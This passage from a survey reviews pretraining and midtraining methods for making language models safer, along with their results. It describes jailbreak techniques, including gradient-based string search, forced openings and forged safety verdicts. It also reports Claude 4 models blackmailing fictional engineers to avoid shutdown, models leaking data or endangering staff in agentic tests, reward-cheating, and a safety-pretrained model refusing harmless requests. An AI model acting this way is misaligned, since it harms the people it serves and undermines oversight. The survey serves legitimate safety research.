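Suppose a document has three sentences, with toxicity probabilities of 0.01, 0.80 and 0.03, and the threshold is 0.1. The average is 0.28, so filtering throws away the whole document. Conditional training keeps all three sentences and marks only the second as bad.

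A third method, unlikelihood training, treats good sentences in the ordinary way but lowers the probability of each token in a bad one.

Korbak and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters, each on 3.3 billion tokens. When the models wrote without a prompt, their average toxicity score was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional training. The score under conditional training was still falling when training ended. Conditional training did about as well as ordinary pretraining on a reading test but worse at writing code. One weakness is that the same classifier labelled the training text and scored the results, so the models may have partly learned to avoid what the classifier detects.

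The researchers then attacked the models with an automated search. In each round, InstructGPT was given four earlier prompts, chosen to favour those that had drawn the worst replies, and wrote 20 new ones. After ten rounds, models with conditional training still scored up to ten times better than ordinary ones on toxicity and on leaking personal information. Conditional training and filtering were the most robust methods overall. Unlikelihood training was by far the most robust on toxicity but the least robust on personal information. In the toxicity experiments, it also badly damaged the model's reading score.

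Every method's scores kept getting worse through the tenth round without leveling off. The search had added only about 200 prompts by then, so a more persistent attacker would probably have made the scores even worse.

Labels worked better when they were present from the start of pretraining. Korbak and colleagues also took ordinary models that were 50% or 90% of the way through pretraining and switched them to conditional training for the rest. On personal information, it took ten rounds of attack to bring the model trained with labels throughout to the score that a model switched late had after one. These results don't compare conditional training with RLHF, because the researchers tried fine-tuning with reinforcement learning but left it out when it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

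### Safety Pretraining

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) combined several of these ideas in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o-mini first scored a sample of web text for harm, from 0 (safest) to 5. Two smaller models then scored the rest, and the researchers used the higher of the two scores to miss fewer harmful passages.

Llama 3.1 8B rewrote passages that scored 1 to 3, keeping the facts and explaining what was harmful about them. For example, a web page showing a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent tells a child what lynchings were. Passages that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and receives a polite refusal with reasons. The researchers then turned those dialogues into articles, which they call moral education. The articles cover ethics in general, whereas some developers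 write pretraining documents specifically about how an AI should behave.

The last addition was a harm tag, a special token inserted into harmful text at 5% of positions, chosen at random. The model learns to predict the tag in harmful text, and a decoding method called SafeBeam uses these predictions while extending several candidate answers at once. At each step, SafeBeam calculates the probability that the tag comes next in each candidate, drops the half with the highest probabilities, and continues with the most likely of the remaining candidates. Because it only compares candidates with each other, some survive even if all of them are heading towards something harmful.

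The table shows the attack success rate as the researchers added each kind of text.

| Pretraining text | Attack success rate after fine-tuning on mathematics |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text (score 0) | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten passages | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with harm tags | about 8% |

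Maini and colleagues measured these figures after benign fine-tuning. All the models first went through post-training that included refusals, after which attack success rates were near zero on four standard benchmarks, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and ran the benchmarks again. The ordinary model had lost much of its safety training, while the model with every addition had kept most of it. This is good evidence of durability under fine-tuning but much weaker evidence of resistance to stronger prompts, since the requests were no more sophisticated the second time.

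The ordinary model's success rate before fine-tuning is also a little uncertain. Maini and colleagues write that fine-tuning nearly quadrupled it, which would mean it started nearer 10% than zero.

Two other results support the idea that pretraining matters. Before any post-training, the ordinary base model completed 44% of harmful prompts, while the safety-pretrained one completed 11%. When the researchers introduced the harm tag only in post-training, the success rate after the mathematics fine-tuning was about 30%, compared with about 8% when they had used it since pretraining.

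Several of the same researchers tested optimised prompts in a follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe text and added the other material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. They then ran GCG, the gradient-based string search, separately on each model.

With ordinary decoding, GCG's success did not noticeably depend on when the model started seeing the extra material, or whether it saw it at all. With SafeBeam, the models that started at 20% or 60% were much harder to attack than the other two. The rewritten text, refusals and moral education therefore seem to do little against GCG unless the decoding method also uses the tag. Even that protection may be fragile, because GCG searched for strings that produced compliance, and an attacker could also search for strings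 that keep the tag's probability low.

The best timing differed on other tests. After the mathematics fine-tuning, SafeBeam worked best when the model had seen tags from the beginning, while ordinary decoding worked best with a start at about 20%. Sam and colleagues can't fully separate timing from quantity, because a model that starts later also sees less of the new material, but they point out that more of it did not consistently make models safer.

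### Safety Reflection Pretraining

Text that is safe to read can still teach a model something dangerous. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with MedSafetyWorld, an invented world of drugs and their effects. A text in this world might mention that drug B leads to heart failure, which is useful for a patient to know. The same fact becomes dangerous when a user works backward and asks the model what would give someone heart failure.

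The researchers removed every text that answered harmful questions, then trained a 135-million-parameter model on the rest. The model refused such questions when asked directly, but when an attacker forced the opening of its answer, it gave the correct harmful answer up to 30.6% of the time. The texts about side effects still contained the facts, and the model had presumably learned to reverse them. Removing the side effects from the data as well brought the attack success rate close to zero, but accuracy on harmless questions fell from 73% to 54%.

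Safety Reflection Pretraining adds safety labels to documents without changing the original text. A program splits each document into segments of up to about 100 words. A small classifier labels each segment as safe, or as unsafe with a category such as violence, and the label is inserted directly after the segment. An unsafe label is followed by a marker that ends the text, so the model learns to stop there. The post-training examples contain the same kind of labels, including one at the start of each answer that judges the user's request.

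Maini and colleagues' tags appear at random positions and can come before the harmful text they mark. A reflection is always an assessment of what the model has just read or written, so it can work with ordinary decoding.

The main experiment used 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The table shows the share of attacks that drew a compliant answer, as judged by GPT-5.4-mini. DirectHarm4, like AdvBench, is a list of harmful instructions. The last column covers attacks that force the answer to begin with harmful text.

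| Where the model saw reflections | GCG on AdvBench | GCG on DirectHarm4 | Forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 35.7% | 21.2% | 64.2% |
| Pretraining only | 60.2% | 22.4% | 65.5% |
| Post-training only | 7.4% | 4.9% | 17.7% |
| Both | 1.6% | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Reflections in pretraining did not help by themselves, because ordinary post-training then taught the model to answer without them. Most of the improvement came from adding reflections in post-training, which takes much less compute to change. Adding them to pretraining as well cut the remaining successful attacks by between 41% and 79%. It also helped the model recognise 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for the model trained on reflections only in post-training. It is unclear whether this would matter in a much larger model. Among models of up to 4 billion parameters, those with reflections only in post-training quickly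 got better at recognising harm as their size increased, but they did not catch up.

An attacker could also forge the reflecting model's verdict. Li, Tang and colleagues tested this in MedSafetyWorld by forcing the model's answer to begin with a verdict of safe. The attack succeeded 7.6% of the time, compared with 3.6% for an ordinary opening word. In a harder version of the world, where a drug acts through an intermediate effect, the rates were 16.8% and 0.4%. The main experiment forced the model to begin with the first few characters of harmful answers, but never with a forged verdict, so the 7.5% in the table may make the method look more robust than it is.

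The researchers also attacked Maini and colleagues' released model, and both GCG and forced openings easily got past its safeguards. The model also refused some clearly harmless requests, such as for a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare and a nappy advertisement. It scored 13% on a test of following instructions, compared with 27% for the ordinary model. Maini and colleagues had found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects. The models in the later comparison differed in both pretraining and post-training, so it's hard to know which caused these problems.

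Safety reflections survive later fine-tuning only while the developer controls the fine-tuning and how the model answers. If the developer mixes 30 of its own examples into a customer's data and makes every answer begin with a reflection, 7% of harmful requests succeed after fine-tuning on harmful data. Without those two measures, 79.5% succeed, and even fine-tuning on school mathematics raises the success rate from zero to about 21%. Anyone who downloads the model can leave out both measures.

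### Removing dangerous knowledge

The filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) aims more narrowly to keep a model from learning facts that could help someone build a biological weapon. The researchers drew a list of keywords from about 24,000 biology papers. Most documents contain fewer than two of the keywords and go straight into the training data. A classifier checks the rest and removes those it flags as dangerous. The process takes less than 1% of the computation needed for training. A stricter version skips the classifier and deletes every document with two or more keywords, about 8% of the pretraining text.

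O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio, which has multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. On the remaining questions, the unfiltered model scored about 44% and a filtered one 34%. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the other options, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering had almost no effect on the models' general knowledge.

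A prompt can't draw out a fact that the model never learned, and filtering held up fairly well against two attacks. One put 16 solved questions before the real one. The other used a version of GCG to find a single string to add to every question. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal signals on harmful subjects. Filtering resisted the GCG strings better on average but the solved questions less well. Combining the methods protected the model against the solved questions too.

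A prompt can, however, supply the missing fact. When O'Brien and colleagues put a paper's abstract containing the answer before the question, the filtered models did well. An AI agent that can search the web could find such text itself. The researchers note that an attacker who can find the right paper could also just read it, which limits how much the model adds. Circuit breaking stopped models from using the abstract, but no defence they tried, including circuit breaking, withstood the abstract combined with fine-tuning.

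Filtering worked best against fine-tuning alone. The filtered models still knew less than the unfiltered one after 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the removed material. Circuit breaking failed quickly, even when the researchers fine-tuned on ordinary Wikipedia articles. But none of these models had been trained as a chat assistant. The tests measure what the models know, so they don't show whether a filtered assistant would refuse a harmful request that needs no special knowledge.

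By the time of O'Brien and colleagues' study, several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data. According to the study, none had given precise details of what they removed or how they checked that the filtering worked.

### Should a model see harmful material?

Maini and colleagues argue that a model needs to be trained on harmful material in a context that explains it, and that leaving the material out makes the model less safe. Their results appear to support this. Training only on the safest text led to more successful attacks than training on unfiltered text, and adding the rewritten passages led to fewer. Sam and colleagues likewise found that, with ordinary decoding, the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe of their four. It also scored lower on a trivia test, at 6.0% compared with 12.7% for the model trained with rewritten text from the start.

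The rewritten passages add both harmful subject matter and a lot of explanatory text, and either could have caused the gain. A fairer test of exposure would add harmful text without explanation. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, came close by pretraining 1-billion-parameter models on clean web text mixed with varying amounts of 4chan, a notoriously abusive online forum.

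They had a theoretical reason to expect that this would help. A model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept i as

max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other concepts j,

where vᵢ is the direction of concept i, with length 1. The value is 0 if the direction is separate from all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. In a toy model, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled, and adding data about them reduced this. If toxicity is rare in clean text, its direction may be tangled up with unrelated concepts, which would make it hard to suppress without doing other damage.

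The toxicity results fit the theory well. Before any treatment, the model trained on 10% 4chan data was more toxic than the clean model, scoring 49.5 out of 100 compared with 41.4. After weak activation steering away from toxicity, it was less toxic than the clean model, scoring 16.3 compared with 36.3. DPO had a similar effect, with scores of 27.5 and 38.9.

The evidence on adversarial prompts is much weaker. GCG succeeded on 80% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 82% against the model with 4chan data. With strong steering, the rates were 46% and 38.5%. Exposure to 4chan data therefore helped only in combination with steering, and the gap of 15 requests could be due to chance. Strong steering also harmed the general language ability of the model with 4chan data more, and a model that writes less coherently may give fewer harmful answers for that reason alone.

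In MedSafetyWorld, rewriting harmful texts to explain the danger protected less well than deleting them. Li, Tang and colleagues kept the texts that answered harmful questions but rewrote them to describe the outcome as dangerous. Forced openings then succeeded 43.0% of the time, compared with 30.6% when they deleted those texts. After harmless fine-tuning, the rates were 62.0% and 43.2%. The rewriting used templates and was cruder than Maini and colleagues' version, but better prose would not remove the basic difficulty, because a warning about a poison still has to identify it.

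O'Brien and colleagues reconcile these findings by suggesting that filtering works for knowledge but not for propensities. A dangerous fact is precise and appears in few documents, so a developer can remove nearly all of those documents. A propensity, such as being abusive or complying with a harmful request, doesn't depend on any particular fact, so a model can learn it from many kinds of text. A model that has never seen abuse may also be worse at recognising it.

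They tested this by attacking two of Maini and colleagues' models after instruction tuning, one of which had been pretrained on data filtered to remove harmful text. The filtered model was substantially more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of compliance, and only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning. These results support the hypothesis only modestly, because both models were small and resisted the GCG strings fairly well.

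The distinction explains much of the disagreement. In MedSafetyWorld, the attacker wanted a fact, and rewriting the texts preserved it. Deleting only the most obvious texts also failed, because the fact could be inferred from the others, and deleting those too made the model much less useful. The biology filter avoided this loss of usefulness because its subject was narrow. Korbak and colleagues' toxicity results fit the distinction less well. Toxicity is a propensity, yet filtering held up nearly as well under attack as conditional training, which kept all the toxic text. Their models were tiny, and larger ones may behave differently.

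O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing dangerous facts with false ones, but this did not work. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite biology papers with plausible errors and added these papers to the last stage of training. The false papers often raised the filtered models' scores on WMDP-Bio, perhaps because they taught the models enough about the subject to guess better. A more promising combination would be to delete documents that contain dangerous facts and rewrite those that are merely hateful or abusive, but none of these studies tried it.

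## Training on documents about how an AI should behave

The pretraining methods described so far change what a model learns about the world, but developers can also change what it learns about AI. Web text contains many descriptions of scheming AI systems, both in science fiction and in technical papers on deceptive models, and a model trained on it may come to expect AI systems to scheme. Several groups have therefore generated large numbers of documents in which AI systems behave well and added them to pretraining or midtraining data.

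### How a description could become behaviour

The proposed mechanism is that the model learns during pretraining to predict what AI systems do, and when a prompt later identifies it as an AI assistant, it continues the text with the behavior it predicts for an AI assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) use the term "self-fulfilling misalignment" for the harmful version of this.

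A rough way to write the idea is

P(a | s) = Σₖ P(k | s) P(a | k, s),

where s is the situation, a is an action, and k runs over the characters the model has learned to imitate. Suppose a story about an AI facing shutdown suggests a schemer with probability 0.4 and a dutiful assistant with probability 0.6. If the schemer misbehaves 90% of the time and the assistant 10%, the model misbehaves 42% of the time. Documents that cut the schemer's probability to 0.05 bring this down to 14%. The schemer is still in the model, though, and a prompt that makes it likely again would bring the bad behaviour back.

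Some evidence for this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026), in which Anthropic placed Claude Sonnet 4 in a story where an AI could sabotage research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, presumably because its safety training had associated good behaviour with the character called Claude.

Demonstrations show the assistant answering a prompt, whereas a document might be a news article, a lecture or a short story about an AI, with no user or assistant. The model then has to apply the description of that AI to itself. But a document can explain at length why the AI acted as it did.

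### Alignment Pretraining

Tice and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its own successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The misaligned action always offers something useful, such as more resources or avoiding shutdown.

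Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from texts about AI safety. For each of the 2,671 scenarios based on articles and similar sources, the researchers generated about 2,800 documents in which an AI faces a similar choice, takes the aligned action and explains why it avoided the misaligned one. They also generated a matching set in which the AI takes the misaligned action. They generated none for the remaining 1,503 scenarios, which came from textbooks. The synthetic documents made up about 1% of the training data for the models trained on them.

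The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |
| Text about AI filtered out, aligned documents added | 4% | 4% |

The researchers presented the two actions in both orders, so a model that guessed, or always picked the first option, would score 50%. The ordinary model scored 45% and the model trained on misaligned examples scored 51%, both close to that. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that good examples change a model's choices, but it does little to show that bad ones make a model prefer misbehaving. The filtering result is better evidence that ordinary web text about AI does some harm.

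The low rate on the textbook scenarios shows that the model learned more than the answers to particular questions. However, this tests only limited generalization, since a single model wrote both sets of scenarios in the same format and on the same broad subjects.

The effect persisted after post-training. Tice and colleagues put the models through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then tested them using a system prompt to request helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on misaligned documents also did better than the ordinary one after post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to train away.

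Developers may not need to pretrain a new model to use this method. Adding the documents only in midtraining, or in an extra stage making up the last 1% of training, changed the base models' choices more than adding them throughout. After post-training, adding them throughout gave a slightly lower misaligned rate (13.2%, apparently without the special prompt) than the extra stage (15.2%), but the extra stage used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens.

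Models trained on these documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests. When the documents were included throughout training, accuracy fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, but only from 53% to 51% on a test of broad knowledge. Each model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

### Model Spec Midtraining

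Tice and colleagues' documents describe what AIs do in particular situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) start instead from a specification, a developer's written account of how its model should behave. They turn it into varied documents that discuss its contents and the reasons behind them, and train the model on these before fine-tuning it on demonstrations.

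The method addresses a weakness of demonstrations, where the same answers can follow from quite different values. In Li and colleagues' example, a model learns to say that it prefers cream cheese to Brie, which might reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or just an opinion about cheese. The researchers wrote two specifications, one explaining such preferences by affordability and the other by American values. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each, then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese.

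The first model then preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion. The second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Models trained on the documents but not the cheese conversations showed both effects more weakly, so the two kinds of training work best together.

Li and colleagues then turned to a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced, and it can protect itself by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The specification explained why fear of being shut down distorts judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were ordinary single-turn conversations with no tools or emails.

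Training on both documents and demonstrations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3 32B. Fine-tuning on demonstrations that included written reasoning, without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

The documents also reduced the number of demonstrations needed. With 41 million tokens of documents, Qwen2.5 matched the results of fine-tuning alone with about 1/40 as many demonstrations. Qwen3 needed about 1/60 as many when the demonstrations had no written reasoning, and about 1/10 as many when they did. But when Qwen3 trained on the largest set of demonstrations with reasoning, its harmful actions fell almost to zero with or without the documents. Either the documents stop helping at that point, or the test is too easy to show a difference.

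The same method can compare ways of writing a specification. Li and colleagues wrote three versions with the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, split them into many detailed rules. Both longer versions made the models safer than the rules alone did. With only the rules, models sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful action. Explaining the values reduced this failure more than adding detailed rules did. Explanations cut it from 20% to 2% for Qwen2.5 and from 6% to 0% for Qwen3, while detailed rules cut it to 12% and 2%.

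### Teaching Claude Why

Anthropic studied agentic misalignment because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the models' safety training was mostly ordinary chat and didn't adequately cover work as agents with tools. In that setting, they concluded, the models fell back on what they had learned in pretraining from dramatic stories about AIs.

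The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on scenarios much like the tests, in which an AI with a strong goal could achieve it unethically, and kept about 10,000 transcripts where the AI behaved well. They then generated better answers by temporarily adding instructions about ethics to the system prompt, so that the AI explained its values instead of just ignoring the temptation. Finally, they tried a quite different dataset, in which a user facing an ethical dilemma asks the AI for advice.

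The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions in three tests where a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Training data | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with ethical reasoning | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
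| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 of the data, although the AI in them never faces a temptation. On a broader automated assessment, they also led to better behaviour than training on scenarios close to the tests. Anthropic saw a similar pattern in its products. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios close to the tests, almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Training close to a test can therefore hide a problem by fixing only the behaviour that the test measures.

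Most of the benefit of the advice data came from the final step in producing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer using the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of the principles Claude should follow. Without this step, the misaligned rate was 19%. The advice conversations are still demonstrations, so the result also shows that demonstrations can generalise well when they contain good reasons.

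Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents, including invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about the constitution, and stories about admirable AIs. Some stories narrated the AI's thinking as it set boundaries or stayed calm in a difficult conversation. None of the stories was about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the rate was still falling as the researchers added more text. Adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misaligned behaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

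When the researchers turned the documents into conversations with the same content, models recalled facts about the constitution less accurately and made up more. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model trained to state unfamiliar facts in conversation may partly learn that the assistant invents things.

Tice and colleagues had much less success with stories. They tried public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, and new stories about a virtuous character, but both worked far less well than documents about high-stakes choices. The rewritten novels alone came to about 880 million tokens, so quantity doesn't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues suggest that too much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery, or that their models were too small to apply its lessons to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic used more capable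 models and stories written to follow the constitution.

### What later training can undo

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results from a test of Tice and colleagues' documents. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini. They trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the aligned documents, another on 340 million tokens of the misaligned documents, and the third on neither. All three then went through reasoning training on mathematics, code and question answering, but no safety training.

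The models still ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, but the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, aligned and misaligned documents mostly had the same effect, and both models did at least as well as the model trained on neither. The three models performed about equally on average in tests with tools. The documents may have helped by drawing attention to AI safety as a subject, regardless of what the AI in them chose to do.

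Kutasov and colleagues found instead that the benefits of training on constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. But they rewarded harmless behaviour during reinforcement learning, which would strengthen what the model had learned from the documents, and their documents explained principles as well as describing choices. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships, either by a charter of fairness rules or by lowest cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 110-billion-parameter model, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 example assignments where both approaches give the same answer. When the two approaches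 later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheaper crew over the charter's choice. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so asking it about its principles would not have revealed the change.

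The documents also had a limited effect on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. For two such rules, they raised GLM-4.5-Air's compliance from 19% to 53%, but a smaller Gemma model's only from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the documents only described the rules and didn't show them in use. Most of these results come from single training runs in a simple invented setting, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading developers have better methods. The 2% result is still worrying, because real training data is bound to contain some examples that conflict with a developer's principles.

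Documents have also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it misbehave much more widely. Tice and colleagues found that their aligned documents gave no protection. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried a more specific remedy for models that learn to cheat on the scoring of their tasks. It trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents saying that such cheating is compatible with good character because it helps developers find flaws. This was meant to stop a model that learned to cheat from concluding that it was bad in other ways, but it did not work either.

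### Tempting scenarios and hostile users

The headline figures from Tice et al., Li et al. and Kutasov et al. come from scenarios in which the model has something to gain by misbehaving, not from jailbreak tests. In a jailbreak, a hostile user wants something from the model, such as instructions for making a weapon, and can keep changing the prompt until it complies. A model that refuses every chance to blackmail an engineer could still answer a disguised request for those instructions.

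Training a model to handle harmful requests safely doesn't reliably keep it from choosing misaligned actions itself. Claude 4's safety training dealt mostly with harmful requests in chat, and the models still committed blackmail. Tice and colleagues' safety data for post-training also focused on harmful requests, and their model trained on aligned documents chose slightly more misaligned actions after post-training than before it.

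The clearest evidence that the two properties differ comes from *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, in which Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same models. They inserted short first-person comments into about 10% of pretraining documents, each judging the preceding text against a constitution. These comments fall between documents and demonstrations, because they are in the voice the assistant will later use. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments throughout, only at the end, or both.

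Adding comments throughout pretraining reduced risky choices in moral dilemmas by about 18 percentage points compared with ordinary pretraining, while adding them only at the end produced no reduction. But against jailbreaks, adding comments at the end worked at least as well as adding them throughout. Across eight jailbreak benchmarks, including two adaptive attacks (PAIR and a gradient-based search for strings), the average attack success rate was lower for every version with comments than for the models without them.

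The jailbreak resistance was also easier to weaken. Replacing the special token that marks the assistant's turn with the plain word "assistant" removed much of it. The models trained with comments lost the most, though they kept their advantage in the dilemmas. Further training on chemistry texts raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in one of the original safety examples for every 20 chemistry texts prevented this. Resistance to hostile users therefore seems to have depended more on what the models learned about refusing in post-training than on the values they had learned earlier.

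Even so, text about good character can help against jailbreaks without containing any. Lowet and Kurzeja (2026), in *Constitutional adapters*, used Anthropic's recipe to generate about 18,000 advice conversations and stories based on Claude's constitution. They made a second set from a handbook about careful work that said nothing about values. Neither set included harmful requests. On each set they trained an adapter, a small addition to the model's weights, and then subtracted one from the other:

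W′ = W + α(B₁A₁ − B₂A₂),

where W is an original weight matrix, B₁A₁ is the change learned from the constitution set, B₂A₂ is the change learned from the handbook set, and α sets the strength. Subtraction removes what the two sets have in common, such as their style. This matters because the handbook adapter on its own made the model easier to jailbreak.

The researchers tested Qwen3.5 4B against two attacks that build up to a harmful request over several turns and adapt to the model's replies. The constitution adapters raised the share of attacks the model resisted by about 15 percentage points, and the subtracted adapters raised it by about 30 points. A system prompt summarising the constitution had a much smaller effect. The effects were smaller and less consistent in three other model families.

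The protection increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 points. The subtracted weight adapters also lowered the model's score on a coding test from 46% to between 24% and 27%. A variant that adjusts the model's internal signals instead of its weights lost only 6 to 10 points. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test attackers who can see the adapter and optimise against it, because they designed the method for companies that keep their models on their own servers.

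A team at Google DeepMind trained a much stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, on documents describing Gemini's good traits, on conversations showing those traits, or on both. Another model then had five turns to make it violate a trait, for example by getting it to change its mind just because the user disagreed. The attacking model could escalate or switch approach after each reply. In a second test, a simulated therapy client tried to get Gemini to endorse delusions.

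Across these and two tests of tempting scenarios, the conversations improved behaviour every time and the documents most of the time. Early versions of the documents taught the model to list the traits without acting on them, and the team spent weeks on attempts that often damaged the model's general abilities. The opponent tried to wear down the model's good character, which is closer to an attack than a tempting scenario is, but it did not try to extract dangerous information.

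## Training from written principles and AI feedback

Besides training a model on documents about its principles, developers can have it apply those principles to rewrite its own answers, choose between two answers, or reason about a request before replying. Each of these uses replaces some of the human work in RLHF.

### Constitutional AI

In 2022, Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harm without any human labels of harmful answers. *Constitutional AI* describes the process, which began with a model that Anthropic had trained through RLHF only to be helpful. The researchers wrote 16 short principles for rewriting answers and another 16 for comparing them, and they say they chose both sets ad hoc.

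The first phase replaces the demonstrations that contractors write in RLHF. The helpful model answers a prompt meant to draw out harmful text. The researchers then ask it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. In the paper's example, a user wants to get into a neighbour's wifi. The model recommends an app, criticises this as an invasion of privacy, then advises the user not to access the network. The model goes through this criticism and rewriting four times per prompt. The researchers then run supervised fine-tuning on a base model, using the rewritten answers mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

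The researchers used 182,831 harmful prompts, about three-quarters of them written by a model. The first rewrite of a response almost always removed most of the harm. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models did nearly as well when they rewrote responses without criticizing them first.

The second phase replaces people's comparisons of how harmful two answers are. The fine-tuned model writes two answers, a and b, to each harmful prompt x. Another model, usually a base model, sees both answers with one of the principles and a multiple-choice question asking which is better. The researchers take the probabilities it gives to the two options, p(a) and p(b), and calculate

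t = p(a) / [p(a) + p(b)].

The reward model then trains on the loss

−t log σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)) − (1 − t) log σ(r(x, b) − r(x, a)).

If a person had chosen answer a, t would be 1 and this would be the ordinary RLHF loss. If the judging model instead gives answers a and b probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, t is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The loss is then lowest when a scores about 1.1 points higher than b, so the reward model learns a mild preference for a. These graded targets worked much better than targets of 0 or 1. When the judging model reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and the researchers had to limit them to between 0.4 and 0.6 to keep the final assistant from giving extreme answers.

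From there, reinforcement learning works as it does in RLHF. The reward model was also trained on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, so AI feedback replaced only the human judgements about harm.

Crowdworkers conversed with two models at once and picked the better answer to each message. They rated the assistant trained through both phases as less harmful than one trained with RLHF to be both helpful and harmless. The model trained through only the first phase was more harmful than that RLHF model, so much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning in the second phase.

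The comparison was somewhat unfair to RLHF. The researchers told the workers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, but the RLHF model had learned from Anthropic's earlier feedback, which rewarded evasiveness. The new assistant was almost never evasive, but when trained too long it developed other habits, such as scolding users or answering hostile questions with "you are valid, valued, and cared for."

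The workers wrote their messages as the conversation went on, which is a harder test than a fixed list of messages. But the results only rank the models and do not measure how often attacks succeeded, and nobody ran an automated search for adversarial prompts.

### Deliberative alignment

During its final training, an assistant trained with Constitutional AI learns the principles only indirectly, from the answers and rewards they were used to produce. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced a method that teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI used it for its o-series of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering.

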